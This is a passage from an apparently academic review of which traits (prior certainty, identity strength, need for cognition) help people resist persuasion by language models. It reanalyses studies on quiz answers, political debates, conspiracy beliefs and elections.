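People can also become more certain without learning anything about the topic. In another experiment that Rucker and colleagues review, students felt more certain of their view of a university policy after hearing that most other students shared it. A person's certainty may therefore depend more on whether the people around them agree than on the evidence they have seen.

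Certainty does not always produce resistance, either. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker, 2008) compared one-sided attitudes with ambivalent ones, in which a person sees both good and bad in something. Across three experiments, raising people's certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion and ambivalent attitudes less resistant. The researchers conclude that certainty amplifies an attitude's existing effects. Someone who is sure that a new power station would bring both jobs and pollution may be quite open to an argument about which matters more.

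Certainty is awkward to test as a moderator because its effects could cancel out in a sample that contains both ambivalent and one-sided attitudes, leaving b3, the regression coefficient that measures moderation, near zero. A researcher can check for this by asking people separately how much they see in favour of a position and how much against it. The amplification idea also suggests that certainty might make people who hold a view for factual reasons more open to factual arguments, the kind language models mostly supply. Jones and colleagues didn't measure whether people were ambivalent or why they held their views, so their results can't test either possibility.

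### How the four experiments worked

The other three experiments largely followed the procedure described earlier for the first. Participants answered a set of questions, then had five conversations with an adviser. The fourth experiment dropped six of the 30 questions. The conversations were short, averaging 1.2 minutes in the first experiment. The first four gave the adviser a track record, and the fifth tested how much that record mattered.

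In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students got no such feedback. In the third, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, and about half of them got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. GPT-4.5 was the adviser in all three. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Its participants were American adults recruited online, who all received feedback and made 263 final decisions in total.

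The experiments also differed in how sure students were about the last question. In the first two, Jones and colleagues used a question on which the student had reported low confidence, averaging 21% and 23%. In the third, they used the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and this confidence averaged 95%. Without feedback, GPT-4.5 changed 89% of the low-confidence answers in the second experiment and 44% of the high-confidence answers in the third.

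### Confidence protects right answers more than wrong ones

Jones and colleagues examined confidence in the 677 pooled conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and had no revealing track record. Each extra 10 percentage points of initial confidence lowered the odds of switching to the model's answer by about 18%. For someone with an 80% chance of switching, the chance would drop to about 77%.

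The effect depended on who was right. The first two rows of the table show the switching rates the analysis predicts. The last row shows how often people would switch by chance, according to the formula in the previous section.

| | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Participant right, model argues for the wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Participant wrong, model argues for the right answer | 83% | 77% |
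| Expected to switch by luck | 25% | 5% |

At 50% confidence, people showed almost no discernment, switching to right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. At 90% confidence, they were 17 points more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one. Among people who began wrong, the fall in switching from 83% to 77% was not statistically significant, so confidence may or may not have made them more resistant. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.003). It became slightly larger when Jones and colleagues removed the conversations in which the model gave up its assigned position, so the model's concessions don't explain it. The analysis was exploratory, though, and the result should be tested in a planned replication.

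Confidence may protect people less than the table suggests, because these experiments had no control group that answered the question twice without a conversation. If the luck formula is right, subtracting the last row gives the effect of the conversation. For people who began right, that effect is 57 points at 50% confidence and 55 points at 90%, so confidence barely reduces it. For people who began wrong, it rises from 58 to 72 points. The formula probably overstates lucky switching, because many people would remember their first answer and repeat it, so the true reduction for people who began right is likely between 2 and 22 points. The 17-point gap between right and wrong answers is unaffected, because the formula subtracts the same amount from both groups.

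The pattern is similar for changes in confidence. In conversations without feedback, students in the second experiment, who began unsure, moved about 45 points toward the model's answer on a 100-point scale from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. Students in the third, who began right and almost certain, moved about 39 points. Half as many of these confident students switched answers, but they moved nearly as far. They also had more room to move, about 97 points compared with 61, so they covered 40% of the available distance while the unsure students covered 73%. Certainty is therefore quite protective against abandoning a belief, but much less so against losing confidence in it.

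The hints in the third experiment are evidence against one possible explanation of why confidence protects right answers in particular, which is that people who are right hold their answers more firmly than the slider shows. If they did, they should have ignored false hints more often than people who were wrong ignored true ones. On the first four questions, which students had mostly answered with high confidence, a hint that only stated which answer was correct won over 32% of the students who disagreed with it when it was false and 25% when it was true. When GPT-4.5 argued for an answer without feedback on the same questions, it won over 48% of those it disagreed with when the answer was wrong and 81% when it was right.

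The difference seems to come from the exchange of arguments. People who were right may have known enough to notice a flaw, or the model may have argued less well for answers it would not have given by itself. The data can't separate these explanations. If the model's weak arguments are responsible, people who were right would lose their advantage against a better persuader. In the fourth experiment, human advisers changed 65% of answers when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, while GPT-5 changed 78% and 63%. GPT-5's smaller gap would fit with skilled persuaders depending less on being right, but it did not differ significantly from the human gap (p = 0.27).

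### Self-rated expertise did not help

Jones and colleagues also asked participants to rate their expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves higher in a field were slightly more confident and accurate on its questions. Self-rated expertise had no detectable relationship with persuasion in physics or logic. In probability, people who claimed more expertise were persuaded more often (p = 0.036), but with three fields tested, one result like that could easily be chance.

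This is weak evidence about real expertise. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and a student who has taken some physics may know nothing about helium balloons in cars. Participants also rated their expertise after the conversations, when losing several arguments about physics may have lowered their opinion of their own ability. A short quiz beforehand, on facts relevant to the disputed question, would have been a better measure. The result does show that self-rated expertise predicts resistance poorly, at least among undergraduates. Need for cognition, which the same participants also reported, predicted it better.

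### Learning whether the adviser was right

Feedback changed how much an adviser's record mattered. The table shows how often participants switched to the model's answer on the last question. The model argued for a wrong answer on that question every time in the third experiment and about half the time in the others.

| Experiment | Initial confidence | Feedback | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
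|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | about 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The 10-point difference in the third experiment could be due to chance. With feedback, people relied less on the unreliable model, but unsure students still followed it 61% of the time after learning that it had been wrong in every previous conversation.

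In the conversations with language models, the only group that did not switch answers significantly more often than chance was the students who began right and nearly certain and knew that the model had been wrong every time. They still switched 21% of the time, compared with about 3% expected by chance, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.067). Certainty protected people much less against an adviser with a good record. In the fourth experiment, people who had learned that GPT-5 was right on all four earlier questions gave up 90% of their final answers, although they had been about 90% confident in them on average. Human advisers with the same record changed 51% of answers.

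Being sure of an answer may help people keep it when a model contradicts them, but resisting the model didn't seem to make them more careful about its later claims. In the third experiment, students without feedback often rejected the model's false claims on the early questions, where they were confident. But on the last question, they were no less likely to follow a model whose earlier claims had all been false than one whose claims had all been true. Students in the second experiment noticed some errors, rating the always-wrong model as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally.

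### Strong opinions in debates with GPT-4

Political opinions offer a different test because people may care more about them than about balloons. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold short debates on 30 social and political questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person was randomly assigned a side, debated either GPT-4 or another participant, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Some opponents received the person's age, education, party and other basic details.

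When GPT-4 had this personal information, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human who lacked it. Salvi and colleagues sorted the questions into low, medium and high opinion strength. For the high-strength questions, the increase was 64% and no longer significant (95% confidence interval −15% to +216%).

This doesn't establish that people with strong opinions resist AI persuasion. The interval easily includes 81%, and each group contains only a third of the debates, so some loss of significance is expected. In their originally planned analysis, reported in the supplement, Salvi and colleagues found a significant effect at all three levels of opinion strength. The study also compared GPT-4 with human opponents rather than with no debate, so this comparison wouldn't show it if strong opinions made people equally resistant to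 both.

The measure of strength has a further problem. A separate group of people rated each question, and its strength was their average distance from the neutral answer:

strength of a question = average of |3 − rating|

The question groups reflect how extreme other people's opinions are, not how certain the participant is. A participant can have no view on a question that divides other people. In an earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the groups correlated "very poorly" with how strongly participants themselves felt.

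In that earlier version, with 820 participants, people who began one step from neutral had 73% higher odds of changing their rating than those who began neutral. People at either end of the scale were about as likely to change as neutral people. These results are weak evidence about resistance because the outcome counted any change, including movement away from the opponent's position, and because people at an end of the scale could move in only one direction.

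People who had thought more about a question beforehand changed a little less, but the result was not significant (p = 0.09). People changed much less on questions that the separate group of raters said they knew more about, with odds 73% lower for each additional point on the knowledge scale. This was the clearest sign in either version that knowledge might matter, but it comes from comparing only 30 questions, and well-known questions may differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as how often people have already heard the opposing arguments.

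The 2025 paper on the debates originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changes the p-value for that comparison from 0.04 to 0.07, so the study doesn't establish that the personal information made a difference.

### Is certainty itself the cause?

Prior certainty is a trait only in a loose sense, because it measures how sure a person is of one belief. The same student could be 91% sure about one question and 21% sure about another, and Jones and colleagues chose each participant's questions partly by how sure they were of the answers. Their results therefore reflect differences between beliefs at least as much as differences between people. A general question such as "Are you usually confident in your opinions?" might not identify anyone who is hard to persuade.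 To find out, researchers could average each person's confidence over all the questions they answered and test whether that average predicts resistance after adjusting for confidence in the question under discussion.

These experiments didn't randomly assign certainty either. The questions people are more confident about may also be the ones on which a false answer is hard to defend. The analysis adjusts for how easily people switched on each question, but it can't adjust for what each student knew about that question, and that knowledge could produce both confidence and resistance.

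The older research offers a way to test this because it shows that researchers can raise certainty without adding knowledge. They could tell a random half of participants that most people share their answer, then have a model argue for the true answer with some participants and the false one with others. A control group would answer twice without any argument. If certainty itself causes resistance, participants whose certainty was raised should move less toward both the true and the false answer. If knowledge protects confident people, the added certainty should not change how far an argument for the false answer moves participants.

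## Testing identity strength and the importance of a belief

People may cling to a belief because giving it up would mean losing their place in a group, even if they privately doubt it. If so, identity strength should predict resistance even after researchers account for prior certainty. No large experiment with a language model has tested this directly. Researchers have usually used a person's party, ideology or the importance they place on one belief as a stand-in for identity strength. Of these, the importance of the belief has the clearest link to resistance, but even people who called their belief extremely important were somewhat persuaded.

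### Four things that studies call identity

A party label records which side someone is on, and ideological extremity is how far their policy views lie from the centre. Both often go with identity strength, but not always. A lifelong Republican who takes insults to the party personally may hold moderate views on most policies. Someone else may want to abolish nearly all taxes but see the Republicans as only the less bad option.

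In *Expressive Partisanship* (2015), Leonie Huddy, Lilliana Mason and Lene Aarøe measured partisan identity strength with questions such as how often people say "we" rather than "they" when talking about their party. A study that records only people's party can't show whether devoted Republicans are harder to persuade than lukewarm ones.

The importance of a belief differs from identity strength, because someone may care a great deal about who shot John F. Kennedy without belonging to any group that cares about it.

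### Identity-protective cognition and its critics

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people often process evidence in ways that protect their standing in groups they value, which he calls identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends if their group disagrees with it. It may therefore be in their interest to believe what their group believes, whatever the evidence.

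The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). Participants had to work out what a small table of results showed. Some saw results for a skin cream, and those who were better with numbers got the answer right more often. Others saw the same numbers presented as results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In that group, skill with numbers helped much more when the right answer suited the participant's politics.

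The theory predicts that people with strong identities resist claims that threaten their group and accept claims that flatter it, whether or not the claims are true. In both cases, they would be poor at telling true claims from false ones. The theory doesn't predict that they resist all persuasion. A chatbot that argued for the group's position might persuade them easily, at least if their initial ratings left room to move further toward it.

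Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand challenged this kind of evidence in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). They argued that people with different political identities also have different prior beliefs, which can produce the same pattern without any motive to protect a group.

A simple calculation shows how. Suppose two people read a study that finds that a gun ban reduces crime. One thinks there is an 80% chance that such bans work, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. Both think that the study is equally likely to be sound, in which case it gives the right answer, or worthless, in which case its answer is a coin flip. By Bayes' rule:

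chance that the study is sound, given its finding = (0.5 × p) / (0.5 × p + 0.5 × 0.5)

Here p is the person's prior belief that bans work. The first person should now think the study has a 62% chance of being sound, and the second a 29% chance. Neither cares about any group, but their ratings of the study would look like partisan bias to a researcher.

Both people should also move toward the study's conclusion. The finding is three times as likely if bans work as if they don't, so the first person's belief that bans work should rise from 80% to 92% and the second's from 20% to 43%. People can therefore disagree about how good the evidence is while updating their beliefs in the same direction.

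The objection shows that the older evidence is ambiguous, but it doesn't rule out an effect of identity. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand adjusted for prior factual beliefs and still found that political identity affected how people judged evidence. They did not find a larger effect among more sophisticated thinkers.

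In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock reanalysed many survey experiments in which random groups of people read persuasive information about policies. Groups that disagreed beforehand, such as Republicans and Democrats, usually moved in the direction of the information, and by similar amounts. If one group's support for a policy began at 30 and the other's at 70, they might finish at 35 and 75. The unchanged gap may be why people assume that opponents ignore evidence. Coppock also found little sign of backlash, in which an argument pushes people further toward their original view.

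Parallel movement is hard to reconcile with a strong version of identity-protective cognition, in which uncongenial evidence doesn't persuade people. It is less of a problem for a weaker version, because Coppock mostly compared parties and other broad groups, and a minority with very strong identities could have resisted without changing their group's average much.

Election fraud is a harder test, because many Republicans' beliefs about the 2020 election are tied to loyalty to Donald Trump, and earlier factual corrections had failed. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that a large amount of accurate, balanced information durably raised Republicans' confidence in elections. The earlier corrections may have failed because they contained too little evidence, and language models are well suited to supplying more.

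### The first large test with a language model

Psychologists have often treated conspiracy theories as the extreme case of beliefs that serve a need or an identity. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), tested whether a language model could change these beliefs with evidence. Their two experiments included a total of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

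Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and participants rated their belief in the sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those who rated it above the midpoint stayed in the analysis. A random group then had a three-round conversation with the model, which received their reasons, their rating, and instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The control group talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes, and everyone rated the sentence again afterwards.

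In the first experiment, the conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). About 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of controls. In the second experiment, which used a less leading question to find believers, the reduction was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). Costello and colleagues recontacted the first experiment's participants after ten days and two months and found no significant return toward their old beliefs. The effect lasted much longer than the changes in policy opinions in the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had mostly faded within months.

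*Science* published an expression of concern about the study after the researchers reported problems in their data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, they had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The sample sizes in the manuscript are also inconsistent, since 774 and 1,553 add up to 2,327, not 2,190. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset, posted in September 2026, has 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Across both experiments, 2,044 people had complete ratings. The overall reduction is still about 20% of initial belief. The dataset's description doesn't give corrected effects for subgroups, so the subgroup figures below are the original ones and may be slightly off.

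The average effect seems secure. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not involved in the study, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). In *Just the facts* (2025), the original team studied 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted through most changes to how the conversation worked. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports that it also persisted when participants believed the model was a human expert.

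### People who cared most moved less

Costello and colleagues tested whether the effect was smaller among people with more entrenched beliefs. They measured entrenchment by the initial belief rating, the importance of the theory, and belief in conspiracy theories generally, but not by identity strength.

The effect had a U-shaped relation with initial belief. The researchers plotted reductions in belief as negative numbers, so the U presumably means that people midway between 50 and 100 moved most and those near either end moved less. A lack of room to move can't explain the smaller effect near 100, because the model was arguing for lower belief and these people's ratings could fall the most. The result fits the evidence that prior certainty brings some resistance. But the relation was weak, and allowing the effect to vary with initial belief explained only an extra 0.2% of the variation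 in final ratings.

Participants rated from 0 to 8 how important the theory was to their beliefs and worldview. The model reduced belief less among people who rated the theory as more important (p = 0.025). Among those who gave the highest rating, it reduced belief by 5.84 points, about half the average reduction in the second experiment. The confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 11.35, so the true effect for this group could be close to zero or not much below average.

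Importance ratings may partly reflect certainty. The analysis adjusted for initial belief but didn't let the persuasion effect vary with initial belief and importance at the same time. Average importance was only between 3 and 4 out of 8, so the theory was not central to most of these believers' lives. Members of organised conspiracy groups might resist more.

General belief in conspiracy theories didn't significantly change the effect (p = 0.108). Among the top tenth of participants, who endorsed nearly all of 15 unrelated theories, the reduction was still 9.07 points.

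Political orientation, political extremism and religiosity were not consistent moderators either, in a regression that included all of them. (Trust was, and a later section covers it.) This is moderately good evidence against large differences. By the formula given earlier, a standard experiment with 2,044 people could reliably detect a moderation of about 2.5 points per standard deviation (SD), but could easily miss one of 1 point per SD.

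The researchers also used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates effects for people with different combinations of traits. The estimated reductions in belief ranged from 6.56 to 20.54 points across subgroups, so the language model seems to have persuaded every kind of person in the sample to some degree. Among people who rated their theory extremely important, individual estimates ranged from 4.5 to 17.7 points, with a median of 9.7. That median is higher than the 5.84 points from the simpler analysis, perhaps because causal forests tend to pull extreme estimates toward the average. The individual estimates also vary so widely that knowing how much someone cares about a theory isn't enough to predict how much their belief will change.

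The direction of persuasion in these conversations is crucial to deciding whom to protect. The model argued against theories that were nearly all false, and a fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims it made as true, so people who moved toward its position were mostly moving toward the truth. People who found their theory very important were more resistant, but they were resisting an accurate correction. They could be like Ben in the earlier example, who barely moves for any claim. They could also be rejecting only claims against their own side, as Kahan's theory predicts.

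To tell these apart, researchers would need to see how the same people respond to false claims, including ones that suit their group. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, show that models can also persuade people to believe false claims. But they chose theories that participants were uncertain about, which are unlikely to be central to anyone's identity.

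### Beliefs tied to a party or a prejudice

Some conspiracy theories are more closely tied to group identity than others. Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 election and by 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. Effects didn't differ significantly across types of theory (p = 0.21). However, topic is a rough proxy for identity strength, since two people who both believe the election was stolen may differ greatly in how much of their identity depends on that belief.

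In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied beliefs with long ties to religious and ethnic identity. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against the theory. A second group discussed working from home. A third did the same, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a dangerous conspiracy theory.

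The debunking conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points relative to the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points relative to the warning message. The warning made the researchers' aim obvious but offered no evidence, so a wish to please them can't explain most of the effect. The reduction is about as large as for ordinary conspiracy theories, which suggests that a topic's links to identity do not by themselves make people much harder to persuade.

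The conversation had less effect on participants who felt less favourable toward Jews and on the quarter who believed most strongly in the six theories overall. One statistical criterion favoured a difference by political party and another did not, and Rabb and colleagues conclude that party was not a significant moderator.

Hostility to another group isn't the same as attachment to one's own, although the two may be related. The objection about prior beliefs also applies here. Someone hostile to Jews probably holds many other beliefs that support the theory, and one conversation can't address them all. That could explain the weaker effect even if participants had no motive to protect an identity. Still, among the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews, the conversation raised their favourability toward Jews by 7.3 points relative to the unrelated chat.

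### Party preference in three elections

Elections test identity more directly, because changing one's mind may mean siding with political opponents. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk with a model that argued for one of two leading candidates. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their preference from 0 to 100, with higher numbers favoring the more conservative candidate in each race (Donald Trump, Pierre Poilievre or Karol Nawrocki).

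The table gives results from the study's supplement, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The third column is the gap in final preferences between people who talked with one candidate's advocate and people who talked with the other's. This gap combines both advocates' effects, so it should be about twice the effect of one advocate compared with a neutral chat. The last column shows how the gap changed for each SD increase in initial preference for the conservative candidate. For Canada and Poland, the effects are for models given the standard instructions, but the participant numbers also include people who talked with models given other instructions.

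| Election | Participants | Gap between advocates | Change in gap per SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 0.8 (0.04 to 1.5) |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.7) |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.1 (−1.3 to 5.6) |

The last column is close to zero in the United States and too imprecise to interpret in the other two countries. These results can't tell us whether commitment matters, because the analysis compares people on the right with people on the left. If strong supporters of both candidates barely moved while undecided voters moved a lot, the two ends would balance and the slope would still be zero. To test commitment, researchers should measure each person's distance from the midpoint or, better, use an identity scale.

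The American gap was less than a third the size of the other two. Americans' stronger partisan identities could explain this, but so could their existing knowledge of Trump and Kamala Harris. The comparison between countries can't show which explanation is right, because the experiments also took place in different campaigns and didn't all use the same models.

Lin and colleagues also report that the American conversations changed candidate preference mostly among people who opposed the model's candidate, but raised the stated likelihood of voting mostly among people who already supported that candidate. Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.6 points after they talked with a pro-Trump model, which had no significant effect on that of Harris supporters. Existing supporters also responded most in the earlier petition experiments, so someone with a strong party identity may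 be hard to convert but easy to mobilise.

A smaller experiment by the same team is a better test of extremity. A model argued against the position of people who held strong views on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Compared with a control group, strong opponents moved 14.8 points toward legalisation (6.0 to 23.7), and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it (2.3 to 8.9).

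Among people with less extreme views, the gap between those who received a model's arguments for the measure and those who received arguments against it was 22.7 points, or about 11 points in each direction if both were equally persuasive. Strong opponents therefore moved at least as far as this group, while strong supporters moved about half as far. There were only 99 strong opponents and 209 strong supporters, so the difference between them could be due to chance. But the experiment gives little reason to think that holding an extreme view generally prevents persuasion.

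None of these experiments included an identity-strength scale. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues recorded political orientation, political involvement and warmth toward each side, and used a causal forest to search for moderators. The most important moderator was trust in AI in the Canadian data and age in the Polish data.

### An experiment that did measure identity

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) came closest to measuring identity strength, in the experiment described earlier that varied a model's apparent country of origin. Their 403 American participants debated GPT-4o about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Beforehand, each person dragged a circle labelled "me" toward a larger circle that represented the topic. The overlap, scored from 0 to 100, measured identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group or cause.

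The researchers used this score only to adjust their other results and didn't report whether people with more overlap changed their minds less. The average overlap was only 25, which is unsurprising for these topics, so the sample may contain few people whose identity was at stake.

Liu and colleagues did test collective narcissism, an inflated belief in a group's greatness, and found that it predicted less attitude change. This trait concerns national identity but isn't a pure measure of its strength, because the questionnaire includes questions about whether the group deserves special treatment and whether others fail to recognise its importance. People can love their country without believing either. The relationship was also weak, explaining about 1% of the variation in attitude change (p = 0.028), and Liu and colleagues had not predicted it. They had expected participants high in collective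 narcissism to resist mainly the supposedly Chinese model.

The experiment had no control group either, so people high in collective narcissism may simply have given steadier answers than others.

In the transcripts, participants who debated surveillance moved toward the model's position more slowly than those who debated social media, but their ratings changed by a similar amount. Identity may make people reluctant to concede a political point openly even when it persuades them. If so, a researcher who judged resistance by how hard people argued would overestimate it.

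Liu and colleagues have made their data and code public, so another researcher could check whether greater overlap between "me" and the topic predicted smaller changes. Without a control group, the result would only be suggestive, but it would be the first direct evidence on identity fusion and persuasion by a language model.

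## Testing need for cognition

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, may also resist a chatbot because they like picking arguments apart. Two teams that tested the trait with language models published opposite results in 2026. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people high in the trait were harder to talk out of their answers, whereas in an Italian project called Talk2AI, such people reported changing their opinions more. Older research suggests that both results could be right, but Talk2AI's design is too weak to confirm this.

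### What the scale measures

John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, who developed the elaboration likelihood model, introduced the scale as a set of 34 statements in *The Need for Cognition* (1982). As an early check, they gave candidate statements to two groups they expected to differ, university lecturers and assembly-line workers. The lecturers scored higher.

Respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as that they prefer complicated problems to simple ones, or that they like being responsible for something that takes a lot of thought. Agreeing with certain other statements, such as that thinking is not their idea of fun, lowers the score.

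The scale measures motivation rather than ability, since someone can enjoy chess problems and be bad at them. Researchers who study language models have mostly used short versions with three to six statements, which save time but are less reliable than the full scale.

### Strong arguments and weak ones

In *Effects of Need for Cognition on Message Evaluation, Recall, and Persuasion* (1983), Cacioppo, Petty and Morris gave students either strong or weak arguments for a proposal. Argument quality had a larger effect on students high in need for cognition, who also remembered more of what they had read. As the elaboration likelihood model predicts, the trait seems to make people more selective about arguments rather than more resistant to persuasion.

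This makes results hard to compare across studies. The table gives invented persuasion effects, in percentage points (pp), for two people.

| Need for cognition | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| High | 12 | 2 | 7 |

A researcher who used only weak arguments would find that need for cognition makes people 4 points less persuadable, while one who used only strong arguments would find that it makes them 4 points more persuadable. With an equal mix, the trait would seem to have no effect. Studies of this trait should therefore include both kinds of argument, or at least report how convincing other people find the arguments used.

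Need for cognition may also affect how long persuasion lasts. In *Personality and Persuasion* (1992), Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty showed students an advertisement for a telephone answering machine. Students high and low in the trait formed similarly favourable opinions, but two days later the opinions of those high in it had faded less. In another experiment, students read a message against a food additive, then one defending it. The first message persuaded both groups about equally, but the second persuaded fewer of the students high in the trait. The usual explanation is that these students had thought through the reasons for their new opinion, so they had more to support it.

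If the same holds for chatbots, a person who enjoys thinking might remember an accurate correction for months, but might also keep believing a well-argued falsehood after a fact-checker tries to correct it. Researchers could test this by measuring need for cognition before a study with a long follow-up and checking whether the chatbot's effect lasts longer among people who score high.

### Less persuasion on questions with right answers

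Jones and colleagues measured need for cognition with one subscale of the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II), which David Modic, Ross Anderson and Jussi Palomäki assembled from existing questionnaires and published in 2018. The version that Jones and colleagues used has 30 statements, three for each of ten subscales. The other subscales include self-control, planning ahead, taste for novelty, wanting to appear consistent and attitudes toward advertising. Students in the first three experiments completed the scale after their last conversation.

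Across the three experiments combined, people who were one standard deviation (SD) more susceptible by their total score were 3.9 pp more likely to switch to the model's answer, and their confidence moved 3.0 pp further toward it. In the first two experiments, the estimate for switching was about the same size but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Need for cognition accounted for most of this. Each additional SD on that subscale was associated with a 3.9 pp lower chance of switching and a 3.6 pp smaller change in confidence. The subscale's three statements, which are about disliking mental effort, predicted switching about as well as all 30 statements did. People who liked advertising and people who planned ahead less also switched somewhat more. Of all the subscale results, only the one linking need for cognition to confidence survived correction for multiple tests.

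The relationship is modest. People 2 SDs apart in need for cognition would differ by about 8 percentage points in their chance of switching. By comparison, among people who began with the right answer, those who were 90% confident had a predicted chance of switching 22 points lower than those who were 50% confident.

It may also not be a clean measure of resistance. Students answered the questionnaire after several arguments with a chatbot, which could have made them less keen on hard problems. There was also no control group, so the result could simply reflect less stable answers from people who dislike thinking. None of the preregistered hypotheses concerned the scale.

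Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether the model was arguing for the right answer, but they don't report whether need for cognition reduced switching to wrong answers more than switching to right ones. People high in the trait could be like Ben in the earlier example, who barely changes his mind whatever the claim, or like Cleo, who changes hers mainly when the claim is true. Another researcher could test this with the released data by adding one interaction term.

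### More reported change in Talk2AI

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,080 conversations between 770 Italian adults and language models. Each person had one conversation a week for four weeks, always on the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) and with the same model (from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral).

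Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their view of the topic. Before each ten-turn conversation, they completed a six-statement need for cognition scale and measures of personality and trust in language models. Afterwards, they rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their initial arguments. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a relevant charity.

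People high in need for cognition reported more opinion change, as did people who were more agreeable, extraverted and trusting of language models. Carrillo and colleagues looked for these patterns with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and then with a regression. The article's main text doesn't give a coefficient for need for cognition, so the size of the relationship is unclear.

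### Why the results might differ

The most important difference between the studies is probably how they measured opinion change. Jones and colleagues recorded people's answers before and after each conversation, while the Talk2AI participants estimated their own change. Graham and Coppock showed that people are bad at this and often report their attitude instead. People who enjoy thinking might also report a large change after a stimulating conversation about climate change because they had learned something or seen a new side of the question, even if they would have given the same rating as before. Carrillo and colleagues recognise this problem and interpret the measure as a person's sense of having been influenced. They found that most participants remained about as convinced of their initial arguments from week to week.

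The models in Talk2AI weren't instructed to persuade people of a particular position either. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), which describes the dataset, reports that a hidden instruction attached to the participant's first message told the model to point out any fallacies in it. Later instructions asked for replies of about 100 words and told the model not to let the user change the subject. The website also suggested ways for participants to challenge the model, such as asking whether it was sure. A model could therefore agree with a participant's conclusion and criticise only the reasoning. Someone who enjoys thinking might welcome the criticism and report a change, but this wouldn't show that they were easy to persuade.

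Without a control group, we also cannot know how much change people would have reported if they had written about the topic and then chatted about something unrelated, such as football.

The two teams may not have measured the same thing. Carrillo and colleagues found that their six statements formed two factors, which they called "seek" (the motivation to take on mental challenges) and "diligence" (persistence). But the "diligence" statements are the two that describe disliking thought, and neither mentions persistence. Questionnaires often split like this because people respond differently to negative statements, so the second factor may reflect wording more than a distinct trait.

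All three statements that Jones and colleagues used are also negative. They describe preferring undemanding tasks, avoiding situations that require deep thought and finding little excitement in new ways of thinking. Carrillo and colleagues, by contrast, describe their susceptible group as high in "knowledge search", which suggests that their result came mainly from the four positive statements.

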